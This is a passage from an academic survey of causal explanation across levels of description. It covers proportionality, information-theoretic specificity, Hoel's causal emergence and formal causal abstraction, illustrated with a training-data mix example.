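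According to Fang and Zhang, part of Blanchard's case is that the shades covered by "red" exclude one another, while the causes on the long list don't. A target can't be both scarlet and crimson, but Sophie can see red while someone tickles her. Fang and Zhang reply that we can remove this contrast by rewording the list as "red, or tickled without seeing red". The reworded list would also satisfy McDonald's requirement that values exclude one another. Rubenstein worries that Blanchard's criterion would count many ordinary causes as mere lists. None of this affects Blanchard's simpler point that someone who hears only the long list doesn't know how to stop the pecking.

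Fang and Zhang define proportionality relative to a chosen range of possibilities. If the range includes tickling, they accept ranking "red or tickled" above "red", a result Franklin-Hall thinks absurd. The pigeon example seems odd only because we assume that nobody is tickling Sophie and that only the colour varies. A speaker at a philosophy conference in Australia in July 2026 went further and wrote this relativity into the definition, so that a cause is proportional to an effect only in the context of a particular causal question.

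McDonald uses the death of Socrates to show how the range of possibilities can shift. We say that drinking hemlock killed him. Critics of proportionality object that eating hemlock leaves would have killed him too, so proportionality implies that the cause was "consuming hemlock" instead. McDonald answers that we normally assume the only alternative to drinking hemlock was not drinking it. If a jailer were going to force either the drink or the leaves on him, it would be natural to say that consuming hemlock killed him.

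In the data-mix example, whether the total amount of code is the proportional cause of the score depends on the range of possible mixes. Under the uneven rule, the total normally has no determinate effect on the score. But suppose the only supplier sells reviewed and scraped code in equal amounts. The possible mixes are then (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), which score 40, 45 and 50. Every total now has a determinate effect, and the total is the proportional cause of the score, even though the code affects the model in the same way as before. If the supplier later sells the two kinds separately, the total will no longer be enough to determine the score.

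Step two therefore holds in a weaker form. Once someone fixes the range of possibilities, causal facts can favour one variable over another. The choice of range need not be arbitrary, since a factory or a supplier limits what can happen, but the laws connecting cause and effect don't fix the range by themselves. Franklin-Hall noted that it is hard to restrict the range in a principled way, and the replies mostly leave this to whoever asks the causal question.

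### Step three: adding stability

A defender might accept that covering more possibilities favours higher-level explanations and look for something that favours lower-level ones. Franklin-Hall considers stability, which Woodward also counts as a virtue. A causal relationship is more stable if it depends on fewer background conditions. For a red target to make Sophie peck, there must be light, and the nerves between her eye and her brain must be intact. For food to make her peck, air may have to carry its smell. The long list of causes works as stated only if all these conditions hold, so it is less stable than the claim about red. Perhaps the best explanation balances coverage against stability.

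Franklin-Hall replies by moving the background conditions into the variable. Its first value becomes "red target with light and intact nerves, or food with moving air, or …", which combines each cause with the conditions it needs. Its second value is the absence of all these combinations. This is the fourth variable in the table. It matches the pecking, covers every possibility and depends on no further conditions, so no trade-off remains. It is also nearly useless, since citing it amounts to saying that Sophie pecked because she was in circumstances in which she would peck. Franklin-Hall compares this to the explanation given by Molière's doctor, that opium causes sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

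Fewer writers have answered step three directly, but the replies to step two also apply to it. Woodward's grounds for separating variables would separate the light from the target, since an experimenter can change either alone. Fixing the range of possibilities works equally well. If the light is on, Sophie's nerves are intact, and nobody is feeding, tickling or stimulating her, then she pecks if and only if the target is red. Within that range, the enormous variable divides the possibilities exactly as "red or not red" does. Step three therefore raises no problem for anyone who has a good reason for choosing the range, and it adds little to the case against anyone who lacks such a reason.

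### Restricting the variables

Another response is to limit which variables may appear in explanations. Some philosophers, following David Lewis, would admit only "natural" properties, those that mark real divisions in the world. Franklin-Hall suspects we would identify these simply by looking at which properties scientists already use.

Rubenstein doubts that naturalness would lead to the right verdicts even if we could detect it. Suppose a pigeon has been trained to peck at red things and at yellow things. "Red or yellow" seems an artificial description of what it responds to. If physicists discovered that all and only red or yellow objects reflect a special kind of photon, which the pigeon's eye can't tell apart from other photons, "red or yellow" would be fairly natural, but it would explain the pecking no better than before. Rubenstein prefers to ask whether the states that a variable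 groups together are similar. Similarity needs a standard too, and Rubenstein thinks it may have to come from psychology or economics rather than physics, because those sciences often group together states that differ greatly in their physical details.

John Campbell proposed that we prefer variables people can manipulate in practice. On his view, we should explain behaviour psychologically because we can change what someone does by talking to them but can't easily do it by adjusting their neurons. Franklin-Hall objects that the right level of explanation would then depend on which tools exist at the time, and that astrophysicists explain events nobody can manipulate. Her objection concerns what makes an explanation good, and she doesn't deny that levels differ in practical value. Neither does Sober, who allows that breadth and depth suit different interests.

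### Ross's case for control

Ross thinks the sceptics have conceded more than they realise. Sober asked what explains one smoker's cancer, whereas Putnam and Fodor were asking about kinds of event. If we ask why lung cancer occurs in a population, a single carcinogen explains only the cases it caused. Removing it from cigarettes would leave the cases due to other carcinogens, but getting people to stop smoking would prevent nearly all cases, whichever chemicals their cigarettes contained. In Ross's terms, smoking has a broader scope of control over the disease. Naming one carcinogen therefore explains too little, whereas Sober thought the problem was that it explained too much.

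Sober could answer by listing all the carcinogens. Ross replies that scientists rarely explain anything this way, that it is unclear what intervening on a list would mean, and that a list doesn't explain why such different causes have the same effect. But a single low-level variable that records which carcinogens a person inhales, if any, needn't be a mere list, and it has as broad a scope as smoking does. Ross therefore has a good argument against citing one realisation but not against a complete low-level description, so the case for more detail still stands. Smoking does have the further advantage of being a single thing to change.

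Ross doesn't conclude that the best place to intervene is always at a high level. Somewhere between 75 and 300 gene mutations can cause retinitis pigmentosa, an eye disease, and they have no obvious high-level property in common. But they all lead to the death of light-sensitive cells in the retina, so a treatment that kept those cells alive could help patients whatever their mutation. This cell death is a later effect of the mutations, not a coarser description of them, so the example concerns where to intervene along a causal chain rather than how finely to describe one cause.

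According to Ross, our choice of outcome may reflect our interests, but once we have chosen it, it is a matter of fact which variables control most cases of it. If the engineer wants every model to score at least 60, ordering at least two units of code is enough under the even rule, but under the uneven rule the order has to specify two units of reviewed code and no scraped code.

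## The view that fit can be measured: specificity and causal information

Ross compares causes by how many cases of an outcome they control. We can also compare them by how finely they control it, which philosophers of biology call specificity. Several of these philosophers now measure specificity with information theory, the mathematics engineers use to calculate how much information a noisy telephone line can carry. If these measurements are sound, we could calculate which level of description fits an effect best instead of relying on intuitions about examples like the pigeon.

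### Fine control and one-to-one correspondence

A radio's on/off switch and tuning dial are both causes of what the listener hears. The dial is the more specific cause because it selects one of many stations, while the switch only starts or stops the sound.

Philosophers developed the idea mainly to compare genes with the rest of the cell. To make a protein, a cell copies a stretch of DNA into RNA using an enzyme called RNA polymerase, then joins amino acids in the order the RNA specifies. The DNA and the enzyme are both causes of the protein. But as Marcel Weber explains in *Causal Specificity Biological Possibility and Non parity*, changing the DNA sequence could produce any chain of amino acids of a given length. Changing the enzyme affects only whether the cell makes the protein and how quickly.

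Biologists also use "specific" for a one-to-one correspondence, as when one type of antibody interacts with only one type of antigen, and vice versa. Woodward distinguishes this from fine control, because a cause can have either without the other. The positions of a light switch correspond one-to-one with the states of its bulb, but the switch gives only coarse control. Under the even rule, an engineer who chooses the mix of code can produce any of the five scores, but the mixes don't correspond one-to-one with the scores, because three mixes score 60. The total amount of code gives the same control and corresponds one-to-one with the score. From here on, "specificity" means fine control.

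### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures how uncertain we are about the value of a variable. If Y takes each value y with probability p(y), its entropy is

H(Y) = Σ p(y) log₂ (1/p(y)),

where the sum runs over all the values. The unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice among eight equally likely options has 3 bits. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, because we can usually guess the result.

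Mutual information measures how much our uncertainty about one variable falls, on average, when we learn the value of another:

I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X).

The last term is the average entropy left in Y once we know X. For example, a roll of a fair die has an entropy of 2.585 bits. Learning whether the number is odd or even leaves three equally likely possibilities, with an entropy of 1.585 bits, so it gives us 1 bit of information about the roll.

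Mutual information doesn't distinguish causes from mere correlations. A barometer reading carries information about tomorrow's weather but doesn't affect it. Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring causal specificity*, therefore measure specificity by what we learn when someone sets the cause by intervention:

I(Y; do X) = H(Y) − H(Y | do X).

Both entropies are calculated for the case where someone intervenes on X, so the measure is zero for the barometer and the weather. Hoel (2016) says in *When the map is better than the territory* that a bulb's on/off switch carries 1 bit about the bulb, while a dial with 256 settings, each with its own brightness, carries 8 bits.

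These figures assume that every setting is equally likely. Griffiths and colleagues show that specificity isn't well defined until someone chooses a probability for each value of the cause. If an engineer always ordered one unit of each kind of code, the score would never vary and the measure would be zero, although the code would still affect the model in the same way. The choice of probabilities can also change which cause ranks as more specific. According to *How Biological Technology Should Inform the Causal Selection Debate*, Griffiths and colleagues count only the variation that actually occurs, while Weber counts whatever variation is biologically normal, and the two approaches give different estimates for the same causes. Philosophers must therefore decide which variation matters before they can use the measure to settle questions about genes.

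### Specificity and proportionality in the data-mix example

Suppose that all nine mixes of code are equally likely. Under the even rule, one mix scores 40, two score 50, three score 60, two score 70 and one scores 80. The entropy of the score is

2 × (1/9) log₂ 9 + 2 × (2/9) log₂ 4.5 + (1/3) log₂ 3 ≈ 2.197 bits.

Knowing either the mix or the total removes all uncertainty about the score, so each carries all 2.197 bits.

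The total still seems to fit better, because the mix includes distinctions that make no difference to the score. Someone who learns that a model scored 60 knows that the total was 2 but not which of three mixes produced it. In 2017, Pocheville and colleagues suggested that the most proportional cause carries as much information as possible about the effect while the effect leaves as little uncertainty as possible about the cause. In 2019, Pierrick Bourrat proposed adding the two leftover uncertainties, H(Y | do X) and H(X | Y). The sum is zero when cause and effect correspond one-to-one.

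Gebharter and Eronen (2023), in *Quantifying Proportionality and the Limits of Higher-Level Causation and Explanation*, put these ideas on a scale from 0 to 1. They measure specificity as the share of the effect's entropy that the cause removes:

specificity = I(Y; do X) / H(Y).

For proportionality, they divide by the joint entropy, which is the uncertainty about cause and effect together:

proportionality = I(Y; do X) / H(Y, X).

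This equals 1 minus the ratio of Bourrat's sum to the joint entropy. Proportionality falls if the cause leaves the effect uncertain, or if some differences between the cause's values make no difference to the effect. Woodward's condition (P) rules out both faults.

For the mix under the even rule, the joint entropy is just the entropy of nine equally likely mixes, 3.170 bits, because the mix fixes the score. Its proportionality is 2.197 / 3.170, or 0.693. For the total, the joint entropy is 2.197 bits, so its proportionality is 1. The same calculations for the uneven rule give the other two columns:

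| | Even rule: mix (a, b) | Even rule: total T | Uneven rule: mix (a, b) | Uneven rule: total T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information about the score (bits) | 2.197 | 2.197 | 2.725 | 1.753 |
| Specificity | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.643 |
| Proportionality | 0.693 | 1 | 0.860 | 0.553 |

Proportionality favours the total under the even rule and the mix under the uneven rule, as we would expect from Yablo's definitions. Specificity also favours the mix under the uneven rule, but it ranks the total and the mix equally under the even rule.

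### Why a coarser variable can't carry more information

The total never has higher specificity than the mix. As the sceptics pointed out, a high-level description can't be more informative about an effect than a complete low-level one. In terms of entropy,

H(Y | do(a, b)) ≤ H(Y | do T).

As long as the nine mixes keep the same probabilities, H(Y) is the same for both descriptions. Subtracting the leftover uncertainty from it gives

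I(Y; do T) ≤ I(Y; do(a, b)).

The two sides are equal only if every value of T has a determinate effect on the score. *Emergence as the conversion of information* (2021) describes this in terms of data compression, where a summary can keep all the information in its source or lose some, but can't add any.

Gebharter and Eronen use this result against philosophers who defend the autonomy of mental causes by appealing to proportionality. They agree with List and Menzies that only evidence about the particular system can show which level has the more proportional cause. But they deny that proportionality measures causal power, because proportionality also depends on how much we can infer about the cause from the effect, while causal power concerns only what the cause does to the effect.

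In one of their examples, the two measures rank a low-level and a high-level cause differently. The low-level cause has four equally likely states, in which the effect has probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2. The high-level cause groups the first two states under one value and the last two under another. It is more proportional (0.085 against 0.069) because it has fewer distinctions between values that make little difference to the effect. But it is less specific (0.158 against 0.195) because grouping the first two states loses the difference between 0.5 and 0.8. Someone who wants to control the effect would do better with the low-level cause.

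Gebharter and Eronen conclude that a high-level cause has no causal power beyond that of its realisations. They judge explanations by the interventionist standard of how many what-if questions each answers, and conclude that a high-level explanation can at best match the low-level one. They expect exact ties to be rare in systems as complicated as brains. For example, if one realisation of a mental state leads to another mental state with probability 0.7 and a second realisation does so with probability 0.69, the low-level description already has an advantage.

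This inequality expresses the sceptics' case for more detail mathematically, and it is hard to dispute. But it doesn't show that proportionality is useless. Under the even rule, the two descriptions are equally specific, and an engineer who knows this can track five values instead of nine. Gebharter and Eronen set such practical advantages aside because they are asking whether high-level causes have powers of their own.

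### Effective information and causal emergence

Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi argued in 2013 that a high-level description can score higher than a low-level one, not just equal it. Their theory concerns systems that move from one state to the next, such as networks of logic gates. An experimenter sets the system to each of its n possible states with equal probability and records the next state. The mutual information between the interventions and their results is the system's effective information. The experimenter then repeats the calculation for coarser descriptions, each time making the values of the coarser variable equally likely. If a coarser description has more effective information than the finest one, the system shows causal emergence. In this version of the theory, the best description is the one with the most effective information.

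Hoel breaks the measure down as follows:

effective information = log₂ n × (determinism − degeneracy).

Determinism is high when each state reliably leads to one particular next state. Degeneracy is high when many states lead to the same next state. Grouping states lowers the result by making n smaller, but it can also raise the result by removing noise or merging states that have the same effect. Causal emergence occurs when the increase is larger than the decrease.

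Hoel's simplest example has eight states. The first seven each lead at random to one of those seven, and the eighth always leads to itself. The full description has just over half a bit of effective information. If we group the first seven states into one, the resulting description has two states that never change and 1 bit of effective information. Grouping states can also increase effective information in a system without randomness. A network of six deterministic logic gates has 2.43 bits at the level of individual gates and 3 bits at a higher level that merges states with the same results.

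The data-mix example has no randomness either. With nine equally likely mixes, the effective information is 2.197 bits under the even rule. With five equally likely totals, the five scores are equally likely too, so the total now has higher effective information than the mix, at log₂ 5, or 2.322 bits.

Hoel explains the gain by analogy with sending messages over a noisy line. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed that each line has a maximum amount of information it can carry per use, called its capacity, and that senders can approach it by choosing their signals well. Suppose a line has four signals, and the receiver can't tell three of them apart. If a sender uses all four for different messages, a 12-bit message takes six steps but arrives with many errors. Treating the three confusable signals as one increases this to twelve steps but eliminates the errors. Hoel sees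 a high-level description as a code of this kind, because it ignores differences the system doesn't reliably transmit.

### Where the extra information comes from

The inequality in the previous argument is based on the assumption that the low-level states keep the same probabilities, but Hoel's comparison changes them. The table shows how often each mix occurs under the even rule if the engineer chooses equally among all the mixes, and if the engineer first chooses equally among the totals and then equally among the mixes with that total.

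| | All mixes equally likely | All totals equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1/9 | 1/5 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1), each | 1/9 | 1/10 |
| (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2), each | 1/9 | 1/15 |
| (2, 1) and (1, 2), each | 1/9 | 1/10 |
| (2, 2) | 1/9 | 1/5 |
| Information that the mix carries about the score | 2.197 bits | 2.322 bits |
| Information that the total carries about the score | 2.197 bits | 2.322 bits |

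Within each column, the two descriptions have the same figure. The total appears to have a higher figure than the mix only when we compare the total's figure in the right-hand column with the mix's in the left-hand one. An engineer who tracks both kinds of code can also order the extreme mixes more often, and then gets 2.322 bits from the low-level description. The same is true of Hoel's eight-state system. If the experimenter sets it to the eighth state half the time, the full description also has 1 bit.

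One of Eberhardt and Lee's (2022) main criticisms in *Causal Emergence* is that the equal probabilities come from outside the system under study. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had criticised the theory in 2017, in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*. A reviewer of Eberhardt and Lee's paper, whose report the journal published, credits Aaronson with noticing how much depends on interventions that don't match across levels. The reviewer sees nothing wrong with Hoel's choice, but thinks it limits the theory to questions about what a mechanism could do, not what a system actually does.

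Hoel acknowledges the change in probabilities, writing in the 2016 paper that moving to a higher level "warps" the distribution of interventions. Hoel treats this warping as the source of causal emergence, but also accepts that no high-level description can exceed the capacity of the low-level system, calculated over all possible distributions. The dispute is therefore about whether equal probabilities at each level are the right basis for comparison.

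Comolatti and Hoel (2022), in *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation*, defend giving states equal probabilities against the obvious alternative of using the frequencies with which they actually occur. With actual frequencies, a light switch's causal power over its bulb would depend on how often someone used it. Equal probabilities avoid this and resemble the random assignment of treatments in a trial. But Comolatti and Hoel admit that equal probabilities can also give absurd results. If your plant dies because a friend forgot to water it, they can make the Queen of England's failure to water it count equally as a cause. Comolatti and Hoel answer that equal probabilities work well once someone has limited the model to sensible possibilities.

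This is a good defence of using equal probabilities at one level, but it doesn't explain why the probabilities should change when we move to another. Assigning the nine mixes at random and assigning the five totals at random are both fair trials, but they are different experiments. We learn more about the score from the second because it uses the rare scores of 40 and 80 more often. Hoel also suggests that nature sometimes intervenes on a system in a way that suits a high-level description. The best level would then depend on the system's surroundings as well as its causal structure.

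### Averaging over realisations

Eberhardt and Lee also object that Hoel's high-level interventions are ambiguous. Hoel defines an intervention on a high-level variable as an equal mixture of interventions on its realisations. Under the uneven rule, setting the total to 2 would mean choosing with equal probability among three mixes, which score 60, 45 and 30 and average 45. This definition gives the intervention a precise effect, but an actual order of two units could use any of the three mixes, and nothing in the example makes them equally likely.

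The reviewer who commented on Aaronson's role replies that grouping states with opposite effects should lower the effective information, so Hoel's method wouldn't choose such a variable. This is true here, since with equally likely totals under the uneven rule, the total has 1.771 bits of effective information and the mix has 2.725. But the method can still group states whose effects differ. In another of Hoel's eight-state systems, the first seven states lead to one another with different probabilities, and the method still groups them, which raises the effective information from 0.81 bits to 1. Setting the system to this group has a determinate effect on the next high-level state, since the system always stays in the group, but not on the next low-level state. The grouping is therefore safe only for someone who doesn't care about the low-level effect.

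A related problem arises when we observe a system less often, say every two steps. To get a high-level description, we could group the states first and then calculate two steps, or calculate two steps and then group the states. Eberhardt and Lee show that these procedures can give different answers on Hoel's account. Hoel's averages treat all the realisations of a high-level state as equally likely at every step, but after one step some may have become more likely than others. *Causal Emergence* traces both the ambiguity and this disagreement to the averages and the equal probabilities.

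### Hoel's revised theory

In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel (2025) responds to several of these criticisms. The revised theory discards any high-level description whose predictions differ from those of the low-level system over the next five steps, from any starting state. It also follows a path from the finest description to coarser ones, crediting each step with any improvement it brings, rather than looking for a single best level. In one eight-state example, merging four states with identical effects raises the score from 0.66 to 1, and further merging adds nothing.

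The new score leaves out the number of states. One of its two versions is determinism minus degeneracy, which equals the mutual information divided by log₂ n. Hoel argues that the original measure missed some cases of emergence because it penalised small descriptions. Suppose eight states form two groups of four, and the system always jumps at random among the states of its current group. The full description and the two-group description both have 1 bit of effective information, so there is no emergence under the old theory, but the new score rises from 1/3 for the full description to 1 for the two-group description.

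Hoel still recommends equal probabilities at each level but says that emergence no longer depends on them, and gives an example in which emergence appears even when the high-level probabilities follow from the low-level ones. We can reproduce this with the even rule by dividing the information about the score by log₂ of the number of values of the cause. If all nine mixes stay equally likely, this ratio is 2.197 / 3.170, or 0.693, for the mix and 2.197 / 2.322, or 0.946, for the total, so the total has the higher ratio under the same interventions.

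But the total carries exactly as much information as before, and it scores higher only because we divide by a smaller number. The revised theory escapes the objection about probabilities by instead measuring how efficiently a description uses its distinctions. Proportionality measures nearly the same thing, and the two formulas agree when the causes are equally likely and fully determine their effects. Gebharter and Eronen's point therefore applies again. An efficient description can be easier to use, but it gives no control that the low-level description lacks.

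According to *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026), the original effective information method chooses a grouping without considering how badly it distorts the system's behaviour, and later versions by other researchers also require the high-level states to predict the low-level states with a set accuracy. This condition is needed because a high-level description can score high on effective information without agreeing with the system it describes.

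## The view that any level is sound if interventions agree across levels

In causal abstraction, the only test of a high-level model is whether it agrees with the low-level system about the effects of interventions. We can predict an intervention's effect by working through the low-level details and summarising the result, or by summarising the intervention and using only the high-level model. If the two predictions always match, the high-level model is sound. Researchers in causal modelling have formally defined this idea in several ways since 2017, and people who study neural networks now use it to test claims about what a network computes.

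### Two maps and one condition

The comparison involves two causal models and two maps between them. In the data-mix example, the low-level model contains the amounts a and b and the score S. Under the even rule, its equation is S = 40 + 10(a + b). The high-level model contains only the total T and the score, with the equation S = 40 + 10T.

The abstraction map, written τ, takes each low-level state to a high-level state. Here it adds the two amounts and leaves the score alone:

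τ(a, b, S) = (a + b, S).

The intervention map, written ω, takes low-level interventions to high-level ones:

ω(do(a = x, b = y)) = do(T = x + y).

The models are consistent if, for every allowed low-level intervention i,

τ(outcome of i in the low-level model) = outcome of ω(i) in the high-level model.

On the left we intervene and then abstract, and on the right we do the same steps in reverse order. Suppose the engineer orders two units of reviewed code and one of scraped code. On the left, the low-level model gives a score of 70, and τ turns the state (2, 1, 70) into (3, 70). On the right, ω turns the order into do(T = 3), and the high-level model also gives (3, 70). The two sides agree for the other eight mixes too, so the condition holds for T under the even rule.

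Under the uneven rule, interventions do not agree across levels. The mixes (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) all correspond to do(T = 2), but they score 60, 45 and 30. An equation for S in terms of T can give only one score for a total of 2, so it must be wrong about at least two of the three mixes. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* attributes a real controversy over total cholesterol to a failure of this kind. Some diet experiments found that raising total cholesterol reduced heart disease, and others found the opposite.

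For one cause and one effect, the condition amounts to requiring that every high-level value have a determinate effect. Woodward had already arrived at this requirement in another way, as had Fang and Zhang. Causal abstraction extends it to whole models, with many variables and interventions on several of them at once. Modellers who use it must also list the interventions they have in mind.

### Exact transformation

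The 2017 paper calls its version of the relation an exact transformation. Its models can include chance, so the condition compares probability distributions rather than single outcomes. If X stands for the low-level variables and Y for the high-level ones, the distribution of τ(X) under an intervention i must equal the distribution of Y under ω(i).

The definition also places two requirements on ω. First, every high-level intervention must correspond to at least one low-level intervention, so that nobody reasons about changes with no physical counterpart. Second, ω must preserve order, meaning that if one low-level intervention extends another, the corresponding high-level interventions must be related in the same way. One intervention extends another if it makes all the same settings and adds more, as do(a = 1, b = 2) extends do(a = 1).

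One of the paper's examples shows what goes wrong otherwise. Suppose X₁ is 1, X₂ varies, and the high-level variable is their sum. Setting X₂ to 0 makes the sum 1, and then setting X₁ to 0 as well makes it 0. The second intervention adds to the first at the low level, but the corresponding high-level interventions, do(sum = 1) and do(sum = 0), contradict each other. Someone using the high-level model therefore couldn't reason about performing one intervention after the other, even though the model predicts the right distribution for each.

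The paper argues that when an exact transformation exists, we can regard the high-level variables as causes and not just as functions of the "truly" causal ones. This conflicts with Kim's exclusion principle, but it means only that someone who reasons with just the high-level variables will make no mistakes about the interventions on the list.

Whether a high-level variable is sound can depend on the list of allowed interventions, as one of the paper's theorems shows. The theorem covers systems in which each of several effects is a weighted sum of several causes. In these systems, the total of the causes is a sound variable for predicting the total of the effects if every cause adds the same amount per unit to that total. Suppose the engineer gives each model two tests. A unit of reviewed code adds 7 points on the first test and 3 on the second, and a unit of scraped code adds 4 and 6. Either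 kind adds 10 points to the combined score, so the total amount of code is enough to predict the combined score but not the score on either test. The theorem assumes that every allowed intervention sets all the causes together or all the effects together. If someone could also fix the score on the first test alone, the high-level model would have no matching intervention.

### Tightening the definition

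Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, found exact transformations between models that nobody would call descriptions of the same system at different levels. In response, they defined a series of stricter relations, and later work has added another. Each relation in the table keeps the requirements of those above it.

| Relation | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Exact transformation | Outcomes agree for every allowed intervention, given one set of probabilities for the background conditions |
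| Uniform transformation | Outcomes agree whatever those probabilities are |
| τ-abstraction | τ reaches every high-level state and determines ω |
| Strong abstraction | Every high-level intervention has a low-level counterpart, and no low-level intervention that has a high-level counterpart may be left out |
| Constructive abstraction | Each low-level variable contributes to at most one high-level variable |
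| Mechanism-level abstraction | Each high-level equation corresponds to its own part of the low-level model |

Their first example works for any two models, such as a model of a toaster and a model of the tides. Suppose each has only one possible background condition and nobody may intervene on either. We can then define a τ that sends every state of the toaster to the one state of the tides that occurs, and another that does the reverse. Each model is an exact transformation of the other, because only the one state that occurs in each has to match.

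A uniform transformation has to work for every probability distribution over the low-level background conditions, which excludes agreement that depends on luck. Suppose the uneven rule holds, the engineer leaves the order to a supplier, and the supplier always happens to send equal amounts of each kind. The equation S = 40 + 2.5T then fits, and the high-level model is an exact transformation. It isn't a uniform one, because a supplier could have sent two units of reviewed code, which would score 60, while the equation gives 45. Beckers and Halpern write that uniformity also excludes unrelated pairs like the toaster and the tides, but their definition doesn't support this, because a map that sends every state of the toaster to one state of the tides gives the same result whatever the probabilities are. The requirements for τ-abstraction do exclude such pairs.

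Two further examples motivate those requirements. In the first, both models contain two variables, say a switch and a lamp. In one model the lamp copies the switch, and the only allowed interventions set the switch. In the other, neither variable affects the other, and the only allowed interventions set both to the same value. If ω matches "turn on the switch" with "turn on both", all outcomes agree. Each model is therefore a uniform transformation of the other, although the switch affects the lamp in only one of them. In the second, the supposedly high-level model has an extra variable that is 1 in every state τ reaches. If it were 0, the rest of the model would behave in some arbitrary way. No low-level state corresponds to the value 0, so the two models' outcomes always agree, even though the "high-level" model is the more detailed one.

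In a τ-abstraction, τ must reach every high-level state, which excludes the extra variable as well as the toaster. Modellers also can no longer choose ω. A low-level intervention now counts as do(T = 3) only if τ maps the states compatible with it to exactly the states in which T is 3. Ordering two units of reviewed code and one of scraped code meets this condition. Setting only the reviewed code to 1 has no high-level counterpart, because the total could still be 1, 2 or 3. Similarly, in Beckers and Halpern's model of an election, setting the votes of all 33 people in a group sets the group's total, but setting one person's vote does not. In the lamp example, turning on the switch alone in one model now has to correspond to turning on the switch alone in the other, so the models no longer match.

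Strong abstraction removes the modeller's freedom to choose which interventions to consider. Beckers and Halpern show that this requirement is sometimes too strict. Suppose the low-level variables are an object's mass, speed and height, and the high-level variables are its kinetic and potential energy. Fixing the mass alone leaves every combination of the two energies possible, since speed and height can still vary, so it corresponds to no intervention at the high level. But doubling the mass of a moving object doubles both energies. The energy model therefore isn't a strong abstraction, although it works if we consider only interventions that set all three low-level variables.

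In another of their examples, the low-level variables are the pixels of a 100 by 100 grid, and the high-level variables count the black pixels in the upper half and in the left half. Because the halves share 2,500 pixels, making the whole upper half black puts at least 2,500 black pixels in the left half. Setting one count can therefore limit the values the other can take. The two counts still form a τ-abstraction, but only for interventions that set both.

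For a constructive abstraction, the low-level variables must fall into separate groups, one for each high-level variable and perhaps one more that the high-level model ignores. Mass contributes to both kinds of energy, so the energy model fails this requirement as well. Beckers and Halpern conjecture that, given a few minor technical conditions, every strong abstraction is already constructive. If so, the requirement excludes little, but it is useful because it shows how to build a high-level model. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, divide this construction into three operations: ignoring some variables, merging variables and merging values. To get T, we merge a and b into one variable with nine values, then merge the values that have the same total. Under the even rule, the result is a constructive abstraction. The paper links merging values to Yablo's proportionality,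 and ignoring variables to the stability that Franklin-Hall discussed.

### Matching the mechanisms

All these relations compare the outcomes of interventions. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) also compares the mechanisms that produce those outcomes. In a mechanism-level abstraction, each high-level equation corresponds to a part of the low-level model. That part must take its input from the low-level variables that represent the equation's inputs, and not from those that represent any other high-level variables.

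A constructive abstraction can fail this criterion. Suppose the low-level record of a test contains the score and the finishing time, which together represent the high-level variable "result". The value of "result" is only the score. The high-level model also includes the number of machines running the test, which has no effect on the result. In the low-level model, using more machines makes the test finish earlier. The two models agree about every intervention because τ discards the finishing time. But the number of machines affects the finishing time, which is part of what represents the result, and no high-level equation corresponds to that effect. Lorenz and Tull give an abstract example with the same structure.

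Lorenz and Tull prove that whether a constructive abstraction satisfies the stricter relation depends only on how its low-level variables are grouped and connected. We could repair the abstraction above by moving the finishing time to the group of ignored variables, so in this case the stricter relation excludes a careless grouping rather than a false prediction. They leave open whether all the constructive abstractions that matter in practice would satisfy it. They also show that, surprisingly, the stricter relation can be defined through mechanisms and overall input-output behaviour, without mentioning interventions.

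### Measuring the error

Few high-level models in science agree exactly with the systems they describe. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) uses the example of El Niño, a climate pattern in the equatorial Pacific. An earlier project used causal feature learning to summarise detailed maps of wind speed and sea temperature in a few high-level states, one of which matched El Niño. The model was informative, but its predictions were only approximate.

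To measure the abstraction error, we choose a distance between high-level states and apply it to the results of the two routes. The worst-case error is the largest distance across all allowed low-level interventions and background conditions. It is zero if and only if the high-level model is a τ-abstraction.

Under the uneven rule, the equation S = 40 + 2.5T gives the smallest possible worst-case error for every total. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that all mixes with the same total are equally likely.

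| Total T | Predicted score | Actual scores | Worst error | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 42.5 | 50, 35 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 45 | 60, 45, 30 | 15 | 10 |
| 3 | 47.5 | 55, 40 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

For a total of 2, the prediction of 45 is off by 15, 0 and 15 points, so the worst error is 15 and the mean is 10. For people who don't mind small errors, Beckers and colleagues suggest measuring the probability of a serious one. If a serious error is one of at least 10 points, that probability is two-thirds.

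The worst-case error can be too pessimistic a measure. When we set a room's temperature to 70°F, we don't worry that the heater will scorch one corner and leave the rest freezing so that the average comes out right, because we know that heaters have fans that circulate the air. Beckers and colleagues represent such knowledge as a probability for each low-level intervention given the high-level one, and use these probabilities to average the error over the low-level interventions.

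The average error is only as reliable as those probabilities. Suppose the engineer orders two units of code, and the software that fills the order sends one of each kind nine times in ten and two of the same kind otherwise. The mean error is then 1.5 points, but the worst error is still 15. If someone edits the software so that it sends only scraped code, every two-unit order will score 30 and the prediction will be wrong by 15 points each time. Code still has the same effect on the model, so an engineer who knew only about training would have no warning. The worst-case error does not depend on how often each mix occurs, but calculating it requires a correct list of the possible mixes.

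Suppose the pipeline always splits the total equally because the only supplier sells the two kinds in equal amounts. The equation then predicts every score correctly, and the error is zero. For these interventions, the high-level model is a τ-abstraction, even though the uneven rule holds. It isn't a strong abstraction, because the pipeline can't produce a total of 1 or 3, and other ways of producing a total of 2 would give different scores. Whether a level is sound therefore depends on which interventions are allowed, much as proportionality depends on a choice of possibilities.

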